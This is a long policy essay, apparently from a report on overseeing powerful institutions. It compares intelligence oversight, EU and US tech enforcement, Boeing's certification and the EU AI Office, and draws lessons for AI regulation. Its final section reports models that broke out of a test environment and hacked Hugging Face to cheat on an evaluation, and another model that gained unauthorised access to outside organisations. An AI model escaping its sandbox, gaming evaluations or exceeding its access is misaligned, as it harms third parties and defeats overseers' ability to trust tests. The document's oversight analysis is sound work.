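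The committee approved its report of about 6,700 pages in December 2012. The CIA answered six months later with a long rebuttal. But the committee's staff had found an internal CIA review on the computers they were using, and according to Feinstein it agreed with some of the findings that the rebuttal disputed. The CIA suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly, and in January 2014 it searched their part of the network. The CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. The director, John Brennan, apologised, but a review board he appointed recommended no punishment. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

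The committee and the executive then argued for eight months about which passages to black out. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, but the full report is still secret. The CIA released its rebuttal on the same day as the summary.

The CIA had some reasonable objections to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on its interrogation programme. The committee's staff did not interview the officers involved, partly because of a parallel criminal investigation, and most of the committee's Republicans rejected the report. The committee's and the CIA's accounts both had gaps, and the public could read only selected parts of the evidence. The report contributed to a 2015 law that limits interrogators to the methods in the army's manual, but the CIA's programme had ended in 2009, so the committee could influence only future interrogations.

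An AI oversight body would face a similar problem if it had to examine a model on the agency's computers. The agency could monitor the inspectors' questions and change the model or remove files between visits. The body would need a tamper-proof record of what it had received, ideally with a copy in its own secure facility. It would also need the agency's internal reviews, since these may contradict the official answer.

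### Overseers whose consent comes first

All these American bodies review operations already under way. Britain and the Netherlands require an overseer's consent before their intelligence agencies use certain intrusive methods, such as hacking a phone or tapping a cable.

In Britain a minister signs a warrant and a judicial commissioner then decides whether to approve it. The commissioners are current or former senior judges, and in most circumstances the prime minister can remove one only if both houses of Parliament agree. They check whether the minister had good grounds to consider the operation necessary and proportionate. In the Netherlands a committee called the TIB, which began work in 2018, reviews the minister's permission. At least two of its three members must have served as judges.

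| | Britain's judicial commissioners | The Dutch TIB |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | well under 1% of several thousand applications in a typical year | roughly 5% of about 2,200 requests in its first year |
| Urgent cases | the operation can start, and a commissioner decides within three working days | the operation can start, and the TIB reviews it afterwards |
| After a refusal | the minister can ask the chief commissioner to decide again | no appeal until 2024, when a new law allowed one to the country's highest administrative court |

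The approval rate was therefore over 99% in Britain and about 95% in the Netherlands. A low refusal rate, like a lack of stop orders, may reflect a lenient overseer or careful applicants. A commissioner can also ask for more information instead of refusing, and the Dutch agencies were working under a new law whose limits were unclear. Outsiders would need to read some of the decisions to tell which overseer is stricter.

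When agencies need prior approval, delays in oversight hold up their work. When the American privacy board loses its quorum, its oversight stops but the surveillance continues. If the Dutch TIB had too few members to decide, the agencies would have trouble starting new operations, and the government would have a strong reason to fill the empty seats.

The Dutch agencies complained that the process was too slow, especially against foreign hackers. A hacker may switch to another server within hours, and the agencies sometimes needed new permission to follow. Supporters of prior approval could reply that the law already had an urgent procedure, and that an agency can prepare for a predictable change of server in its first request. This reply is less convincing if hackers change servers every day, because the agencies would then be using the urgent procedure routinely.

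In 2024 the Netherlands adopted a temporary law for investigations of countries with offensive hacking programmes. Once the agencies have permission to pursue a target, they can follow it to new servers without asking the TIB each time. A second oversight body monitors these operations while they run and can order the agencies to stop. The TIB's technical expert, Bert Hubert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan, which he thought weakened oversight. The law addresses a real problem, but it replaces a refusal in advance with a later stop order, which the second body can issue only after it notices something wrong.

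Prior approval also depends on what the judges know. America's surveillance court had repeatedly approved the collection of phone records before the privacy board concluded that the programme had produced little of value. The court had normally heard only the government's side. The board had studied how the programme had worked over several years, which a judge deciding a single application can rarely do.

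### Secrecy and opaque models

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor and former White House lawyer Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes it harder for Congress, courts and inspectors general to check secret operations on the public's behalf. The public already cannot see inside the black box of national security work, and many AI models add a second black box because even their users may not know why they produce a particular answer.

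Secrecy and the opacity of AI models make each other worse. Outside researchers often find faults in a civilian model by testing it in ways its developer did not expect, but they cannot test a classified one. The small group with security clearances has to find the faults alone, and few of its members are AI specialists. When a human analyst recommends a target, an investigator can ask for the reasons. When a model recommends it, an agency may seem cooperative by handing over every document it has, yet still be unable to explain the choice.

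Deeks proposes that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of AI much as it regulates covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. This would at least identify a responsible person and create a record. But a president may approve a system without understanding it, and the members of Congress who receive the notice may not understand it either. For especially secret operations, the executive sometimes informs only eight leaders of Congress, who cannot discuss what they hear with their staff. A notice about a model would be of little use to these leaders without test results and someone qualified to interpret the results.

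An investigator who cannot explain a model's answer can still establish which version the agency used, how old the data was, what tests the model had passed, what the operator saw on the screen and how long the operator took to decide. These facts are available only if the system records them and nobody deletes the records.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. The death toll is uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports about 120 children killed, while *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (Alaska Native News, 2026) reports more than 150 children and over a dozen teachers.

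The American military was using Maven, a system by the software company Palantir that uses AI to help select targets, and with its help struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The role of AI in this strike is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

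Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, even though Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026). A supplier that cannot find out whether the military used its model in a fatal strike cannot correct a fault in the model or warn other customers.

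These explanations are compatible. A person may have approved a target that software had ranked highly on the basis of an old photograph. It would then be misleading either to blame only the software or to clear it because a person made the final decision. At 1,000 targets a day, the military was striking a new target every 86 seconds on average. Many people may have worked on the list in parallel and over a long period, so this average does not measure how long anyone considered the school. An investigator would need the records to find that out.

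The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In June the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Mabourakh's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), an opinion article that accuses the administration of stonewalling, says the investigation was complete by 10 July. Lawmakers demanded the findings three days later, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

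The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. The public has only leaks and second-hand accounts. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the US knew within hours that its own forces were responsible. PressTV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an obvious interest in the story. But the Pentagon makes false accounts harder to correct by keeping the report secret.

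Several other bodies could investigate, though each has a serious limitation.

| Who could investigate | What it could contribute | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's inspector general | interviews and classified records | the defence secretary can forbid an inquiry into operational plans |
| The armed services committees of Congress | subpoenas, public hearings and control of funds | members must agree to use these powers, and the executive controls the secret files |
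| The Pentagon's testing office | evidence of how well Maven worked before the war | half its former staff, and no role in punishing anyone |
| The privacy board | experience with secret programmes | a mandate limited to counterterrorism, and no new projects without a quorum |
| United Nations investigators | witnesses and evidence from the site | no right to American military records |

Congress has the best chance of getting the report released, because it can withhold money from a programme until the Pentagon hands over the findings. It could demand a public version that leaves out sources and weapons details but states how old the intelligence was, whether anyone gave a warning and what part AI played. The military has good reasons to hide some facts from an enemy in wartime, but it no longer seems to have one for hiding the age of a photograph of a destroyed school.

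Britain's method would not work for each strike, since no judge could review a target every 86 seconds. An overseer could instead approve the system before a war and set conditions for its use. The conditions might limit the age of the images, require a check against a current list of schools and hospitals, or cap the number of targets one officer can approve in an hour. If press reports about the Minab strike are right, the first two conditions might have prevented it, whether a person or a model made the mistake.

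The military would object that such limits cause delays, and sometimes deaths, when an enemy is about to fire. Commanders could have an urgent procedure, as in the Netherlands, with an automatic report to the overseer afterwards. But a school building does not move, so in a case like this there would have been time to check.

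## The enforcement record against large companies

A company has fewer ways to resist oversight than an army. It cannot classify its files, and a regulator can fine it or take it to court. European and American regulators have used these powers against some very large companies. The size of the fine has usually mattered less than whether the regulator could make the company stop the offending conduct.

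### Data-protection fines and the Irish regulator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its European headquarters. For Google, Meta, TikTok and X, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Its fines total almost four times those of France, the second-highest, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*.

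By April 2026, Ireland had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines listed on the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal delays confirmation.

| Organisations | Fines | Collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | €4,035 million | €17.5 million | 0.4% |
| All others, such as banks, councils and health services | €3.3 million | €2.6 million | 80% |

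Technology companies that appeal their fines may still have to pay them, but appeals can take years, and a company can keep earning from a disputed practice in the meantime. WhatsApp's €225 million fine, from August 2021, was still under appeal more than four and a half years later. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* gives Vodafone as an example of a company that instead cooperated, improved its processes and paid.

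The decisions also took years. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's organisation filed complaints about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp obtained permission to use personal data. Ireland did not decide them until December 2022 and January 2023. Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States in 2013, and the fine came in 2023. A 2025 EU regulation sets a normal deadline of 15 months for such investigations, but it applies only from 2027.

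Other European regulators can object to a draft decision by the Irish regulator. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, makes a binding decision. The board has repeatedly made the outcome harsher than the Irish regulator proposed.

| Case | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices, 2021 | fine of €30–50 million | fine of €225 million |
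| Facebook's personalised advertising, 2022 | fine of €28–36 million, with Facebook's legal basis accepted | fine of €210 million, with the legal basis rejected |
| Facebook's data transfers, 2023 | order to suspend transfers, no fine | the order and a fine of €1.2 billion |

Critics accuse Ireland of being lenient towards companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. Its draft decisions fit that accusation but do not prove regulatory capture. In the transfers case, Ireland proposed the measure that could have hurt Facebook most, and argued that adding a fine would be disproportionate. It also has to defend its decisions in court, which makes a regulator cautious. The more useful lesson for an AI oversight body is that a company's host country should not have the final say. This adds delay, because the other regulators need time to object and the company gets another decision to challenge.

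Even after these increases, the fines were small for Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its Irish fines from 2021 to 2024 total about €2.85 billion, or roughly 0.6% of its revenue in those years.

Meta's advertising is the best test of whether its conduct changed. After the 2022 decision, the company continued the advertising but claimed a "legitimate interest" in using people's data instead of relying on its contract with them. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on that basis too, and Norway's regulator temporarily banned the practice in Norway, with a penalty of about $100,000 a day. The sum was trivial for Meta, but in October the European board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Within days Meta announced that users could either consent or pay for a version without advertisements. The ban and the court ruling led Meta to offer this choice,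 which the €210 million fine had not done, though critics doubted that users could choose freely.

Orders can also fail. Facebook never had to obey the order to suspend data transfers to the United States, because the EU and the US government agreed on new rules for them before the deadline.

The Irish regulator got its quickest result without a fine. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, its AI model. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected that summer, and a month later it made the commitment permanent. Courts can act this fast if the regulator knows about the practice while it is still happening. The agreement did not settle how X could use AI in general, and in February 2026 the regulator opened another investigation into X that covers Grok, as The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action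 against Big Tech* (2026) reports.

### The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU put the European Commission in charge of enforcing two newer laws against the largest platforms, so no single host country can hold up a case. The Digital Markets Act limits how "gatekeepers", the biggest platforms, treat rivals and business customers, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content, advertising and other risks on large platforms, with fines of up to 6%.

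In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, its first fines under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026 it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers can direct customers to cheaper offers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The two investigations took more than two years. Older competition cases were slower, and in one it was almost eight years before Google lost its final appeal against a fine of over $4 billion.

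Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the search fine came to 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a breach that had lasted 28 months. Alphabet takes in that much in about eleven hours. The threat of further penalties was more serious. PPC Land (2026) notes that Google had 60 days to comply or face periodic payments. The law caps these at 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €48 million a day for Alphabet. Ten days of maximum penalties would therefore cost more than the original fine.

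The Commission also got some change before it issued the fine. Google had begun testing a new layout for its search results, which the Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance", according to Tech Policy Press. A group representing rival services wants a more lasting change. The decision does not yet cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google now places above many search results, and the Commission is still discussing them with the company. If a regulator takes two years to rule on a product, the company may already have moved its customers to another one.

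Apple and Meta also changed some practices after their fines, under threat of periodic penalties. Apple rewrote its App Store terms on the day of its deadline in June 2025. Meta agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026, nearly eight years after Schrems's organisation first complained. Apple has also withheld several new features from European customers and blamed the law, which makes voters bear some of the consequences of enforcement.

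The Commission's most striking success under the Digital Services Act involved no fine. In April 2024 TikTok was offering users in France and Spain points for watching videos, and they could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened a case, warned that the scheme might be addictive, and threatened to suspend it. TikTok withdrew the scheme two days later and made the withdrawal binding in August. However, the scheme was new and minor, so TikTok could give it up more easily than it could change a main source of income.

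X resisted for longer. The Commission opened its case in December 2023 and two years later fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's blue check marks misled users about who had been verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The fine brought the US government into the dispute.

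### American trade threats and visa bans

President Trump had already threatened a Section 301 trade investigation in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google under ordinary competition law (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 of the US Trade Act lets the government impose tariffs or other restrictions on countries whose practices it considers unfair. In December, after the fine on X, the office of the US Trade Representative named European companies it might target, including the software company SAP, the logistics company DHL and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. None of these companies was involved in the X case, but each could complain to its own government.

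On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, who had helped to create and enforce the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner and had left office more than a year earlier. The others led organisations that monitor online hate and disinformation. *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes the State Department as accepting that their conduct "may have been legal" at home. Removal protection and a fixed term do not protect against this kind of penalty, because a foreign government can impose it on former officials and on outsiders who report violations.

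The US government argues that the EU treats American companies unfairly. Five of the first six gatekeepers were American, and the sixth was Chinese. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer says European service companies have operated freely in the United States for decades, while American ones support millions of jobs and more than $100 billion of direct investment in Europe, according to Fortune (2025). *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, sets out what a trade case might contain if talks fail.

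The American government also accuses the EU of censorship. European law requires platforms to deal with speech that the American constitution would protect, and a platform may find it simplest to apply one rule everywhere. Breton gave this argument some support in August 2024, when he published a letter warning Elon Musk about harmful content just before Musk interviewed Trump on X. The Commission said it had not approved the letter.

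According to the ABA Journal, the Commission replies that it has a "sovereign right" to regulate its own market. The gatekeeper thresholds depend on size and number of users, not nationality, and some of the businesses that complain about gatekeepers are American. Kaye, a former United Nations expert on free expression, denies in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026) that Europe practises censorship or discriminates between viewpoints. The X decision supports him at least in part, because it did not order the company to remove any opinion. The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss, because a neutral threshold can still affect mainly one country's companies, and legislators knew which companies it would cover.

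The pressure increased in 2026. In April Greer said trade threats were meant to get "outcomes" and credited the US government with stopping France from raising its digital services tax to 6% (The Korea Times, 2026), though France may have had other reasons for not raising it. On 24 July, the day after the Google fines, Trump promised an immediate Section 301 investigation and said the penalties would be reversed. Hallam (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*, notes that Trump wrongly claimed the EU had not explained its fines. Trump also said Google's fines totalled more than $18 billion. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts the company's EU competition penalties at €10.38 billion, or about $12 billion, over nearly twenty years.

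In October the US government warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). Keeping the tariffs because of a decision about search results would hurt steelmakers and their workers, which gives their governments a reason to ask the Commission to relent. USTR (2026) did not carry out this threat when it published trade findings against 14 economies in November, because those findings concern excess manufacturing capacity.

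The threats have not stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google two days after American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade case, and Lrytas' *„Politico“: Europa mokosi iš savo klaidų* (2026) reports that the EU now avoids answering each new threat with countermeasures. The fines were far below the legal maximum, which may be a result of the threats, but the Commission could also have set them low because the law is new and Google was already testing changes. Any effect of the threats would be hardest to see in cases the Commission decided not to open. The same Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, so an American government could also use steel tariffs against an AI stop order.

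### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

American regulators can punish an American company without risking a trade war. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and a much larger share than any of the European fines described above. Facebook had promised in a 2012 settlement not to mislead users about who could see their data. After newspapers revealed in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, the FTC investigated again and found that Facebook had broken its promise.

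Besides the fine, the settlement imposed a 20-year conduct order. Facebook had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors and document a privacy review of every new product. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face personal penalties for a false certificate. An outside assessor would examine its privacy programme every two years. Facebook would choose and pay the assessor, but the FTC had to approve the choice, a safeguard that the factory audits in Gujarat lacked.

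Two of the five commissioners voted against the FTC's settlement with Facebook, including Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump later dismissed. They objected that it did not limit what data Facebook could collect, and that the FTC gave up claims that Facebook's officers had broken the 2012 order. Facebook's share price rose on the day newspapers reported the amount, so investors evidently did not expect the new order to damage the business. The rise does not prove that they thought the fine was cheap, because they already expected one of up to $5 billion.

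Facebook did change its internal procedures. By 2023 the company, now called Meta, said it had spent $5.5 billion on its privacy programme since the settlement. But in May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor had found serious gaps in that programme. The FTC also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app, and of giving some app developers access to data after promising to cut them off. Some of this conduct dated from before the settlement's conduct order took effect.

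The FTC proposed a stronger order that would bar Meta from profiting from minors' data, and from launching new products until the assessor had confirmed that the privacy programme worked. Meta called the move a political stunt and challenged the FTC's procedure in court. Two years later the FTC had still not adopted the changes. The original order gave the FTC better information about Meta's failings, but the FTC had to start another long dispute to act on them. An AI regulator could write the consequence into the first order, so that a bad assessment automatically pauses new releases until the company fixes the problem.

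Facebook paid the fine, so the people who made the decisions bore little of it. Shareholders later sued Zuckerberg and other directors, claiming that Facebook had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The directors denied wrongdoing and settled for $190 million in 2025.

### Boeing and the limits of delegation

Facebook's regulator examined the company's conduct after the fact, whereas airliners need approval before they carry passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff to check every part of a new design. The law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

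Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS was originally designed to make small adjustments at high speed. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and let it act on data from a single sensor. The company did not make the significance of these changes clear to the FAA's safety engineers, and a Boeing pilot persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

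As the design changed, the FAA delegated more of the work of certifying it to Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing's share rose from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a company survey that year, 39% of responding Boeing employees with delegated authority reported possible undue pressure. They were judging colleagues' work, and their own managers also wanted to meet those colleagues' deadlines.

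In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia repeatedly triggered MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, the same fault led to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the EU did so a day later. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had done so.

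The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and let pilots overpower it. Airlines had to train pilots in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid because it would make the aircraft harder to sell. The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, and its chief executive lost his job. Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about one eightieth of the cost of the grounding.

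The grounding also put the burden of delay on Boeing. Boeing could have paid a fine and kept flying, but the grounding cut off its income from new deliveries until it satisfied the regulator. It had to produce evidence of safety, and it lost money each month it took to do so. In the European cases, delay usually favoured the company.

The grounding did not fix every problem with the 737 MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of one in flight because workers had failed to refit four bolts, a fault unrelated to MCAS. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and capped Boeing's production of the model at 38 a month until October 2025. Such a cap resembles a partial stop order, since it both punishes the company and reduces the danger.

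AI regulators will be tempted to delegate testing to developers, who employ most of the people able to test a frontier model. The 737 MAX suggests two limits on delegation. A company's employees should not approve features that could cause a disaster, and any significant change should cancel earlier approvals, since a model, like the plane's MCAS software, can become more powerful after the review. Withdrawing a model would be harder than grounding a plane once users have downloaded copies. When the FAA hesitated to ground the 737 MAX, regulators in other countries acted, but few countries could yet do the same for AI.

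### Meta's Oversight Board

No law requires Meta to obey its Oversight Board, but the company generally keeps its promise to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. In 2021 the Board decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14. Just Security describes a later case in which Meta restored an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities after wrongly removing it. But users submitted more than a million appeals in roughly the Board's first year, so binding rulings directly decide very few of them.

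A Cambodian case shows the difference between the Board's binding rulings and its advice. In 2023 the Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Prime Minister Hun Sen threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta did so. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined. Cambodia's government then barred 22 Board members from the country, two and a half years before the American visa bans on Europeans.

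The Board also depends on Meta for the facts. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Facebook also said that its system of special treatment for prominent users covered only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that the system had covered millions of users, and the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The Board had no right to search the company's files, so it took a leak by an employee, Frances Haugen, to expose the problem.

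After the leak, the Board examined the system and made 32 recommendations, most of which Meta accepted at least in part. A Board committee tracks what Meta does with its advice and publishes the results. The Board gained this influence over policy without any government passing a law.

Meta initially paid $130 million into the Board's trust and added $150 million in 2022. It cannot take this money back, which protects the members for a few years, but it can decline to add more. A founding member writes in Just Security that the arrangement has not compromised the Board, and the members have criticised Meta in public. Still, the article proposes an industry-wide fund and a way for the Board to present its annual report to Meta's directors and shareholders.

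In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting its Oversight Board. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and asked it to assess the effects on human rights. By then the new rules had been in force for more than three months, and the Board could overturn Meta's decisions only on individual posts.

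## Public AI bodies in operation

Meta's Oversight Board has only the powers that Meta gave it. A public body can get its powers from a legislature, but most of the first public AI bodies have few. The European AI Office is an exception, as it can demand documents from companies and fine them. The UK AI Security Institute and the American federal testing centre can examine unreleased models only if the developer agrees. California and New York have chosen offices whose main job is to receive reports.

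### The European AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024 within its department for digital policy, rather than as a separate agency. The AI Act gives the Commission the powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission leaves the daily work to the Office. The Office's staff answer to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. Its head has no fixed term or protection from removal, and it has no budget of its own. The Office would probably score near the bottom of Gilardi's index of formal independence.

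The commissioners are better protected, because the EU's treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government and no national government can dismiss one. But they also negotiate tariffs with the United States and want European companies to adopt AI faster. If the AI Office's staff proposed to withdraw an American model from the market, the commissioners would have to weigh the proposal against the tariff negotiations and the goal of faster adoption, while the head of a separate agency would be responsible only for oversight.

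The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A case may start with a tip, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Office has opened confidential channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, and for businesses that build products on another company's model. The Office also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a simple majority of the panel can send the Commission an alert about a model, which lets the Commission use its powers of investigation.

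The European Commission can then ask the company for documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. For these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators were testing, a protection that the US Senate's investigators did not have at the CIA.

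The Commission chooses the outside experts, and the company can object but cannot veto the choice. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any owners, managers or staff the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This avoids one of the main faults of Gujarat's original audit system.

A provider that breaks the rules or refuses a request, including one to restrict or recall its model, risks a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

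Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the end of the violation to impose the fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court does not count. A company therefore cannot easily escape a fine by stalling, but it may replace the model many times in ten years.

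In an urgent case, the Commission can issue a stop order much sooner, keeping a model off the market before it formally opens proceedings, if early evidence points to a violation and a risk of serious damage. This could prevent companies from earning money from a disputed practice for years, as happened in the European cases. However, the Commission wrote this power into its own implementing regulation, and the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention it. A company could argue in court that the Commission had given itself more power than the legislators gave it.

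### Critics of the procedure

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, raised concerns about the scope of access to models, and the technology industry group CCIA Europe (2026) asked for "significant improvements". The companies have a real interest to protect, because anyone who stole a model's weights from the Commission's evaluators would have the whole model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, was more positive. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the legal certainty the draft would bring.

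The final version of the European Commission's implementing regulation for AI Act enforcement gives companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The draft allowed as little as 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Both versions give the Commission access to weights and source code.

Another procedure, for AI systems rather than the models inside them, was still a draft in November. It would apply to products that the AI Office also supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Without it, a small business that depends on a developer's model may be afraid to report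 that developer.

When member states negotiated the Office's powers over these systems, an early text required it to open a case whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that a later text allowed this but did not require it. Regulators need some discretion, as Gujarat's targeted inspections showed, but discretion also lets an office drop a politically awkward case, so it should at least have to record its reasons for doing so.

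### Forty people and the first requests

*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that, before August, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. By either count, the team is small for the job of judging the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control at every company that sells a frontier model in Europe. Outside experts can help with the tests, but the staff still have to decide what to test and defend the result in court.

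The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office was very cooperative before August but now expects providers to have their documents ready. Providers of the riskiest models had to answer additional questions about how they control the risks.

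Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. The Commission did not send these questions to all providers, because it was already in close contact with some. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

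Euractiv reports that a company that ignores such a request gets another one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusal is punishable in itself. The Commission can therefore punish a company for withholding evidence without first proving that its model is dangerous.

### A test that got out of the laboratory

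The AI Office's first hard case involved two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. A model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

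It is unclear how soon the Commission learned of the OpenAI incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be right if the notice came after the post.

Lawyers told reporters that the AI Act may not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that this exception applies when a model breaks into another company's servers. A company could reply that the exception is meant for planned trials, not accidents. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe, because its provider would then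 have had a continuing duty to reduce serious risks.

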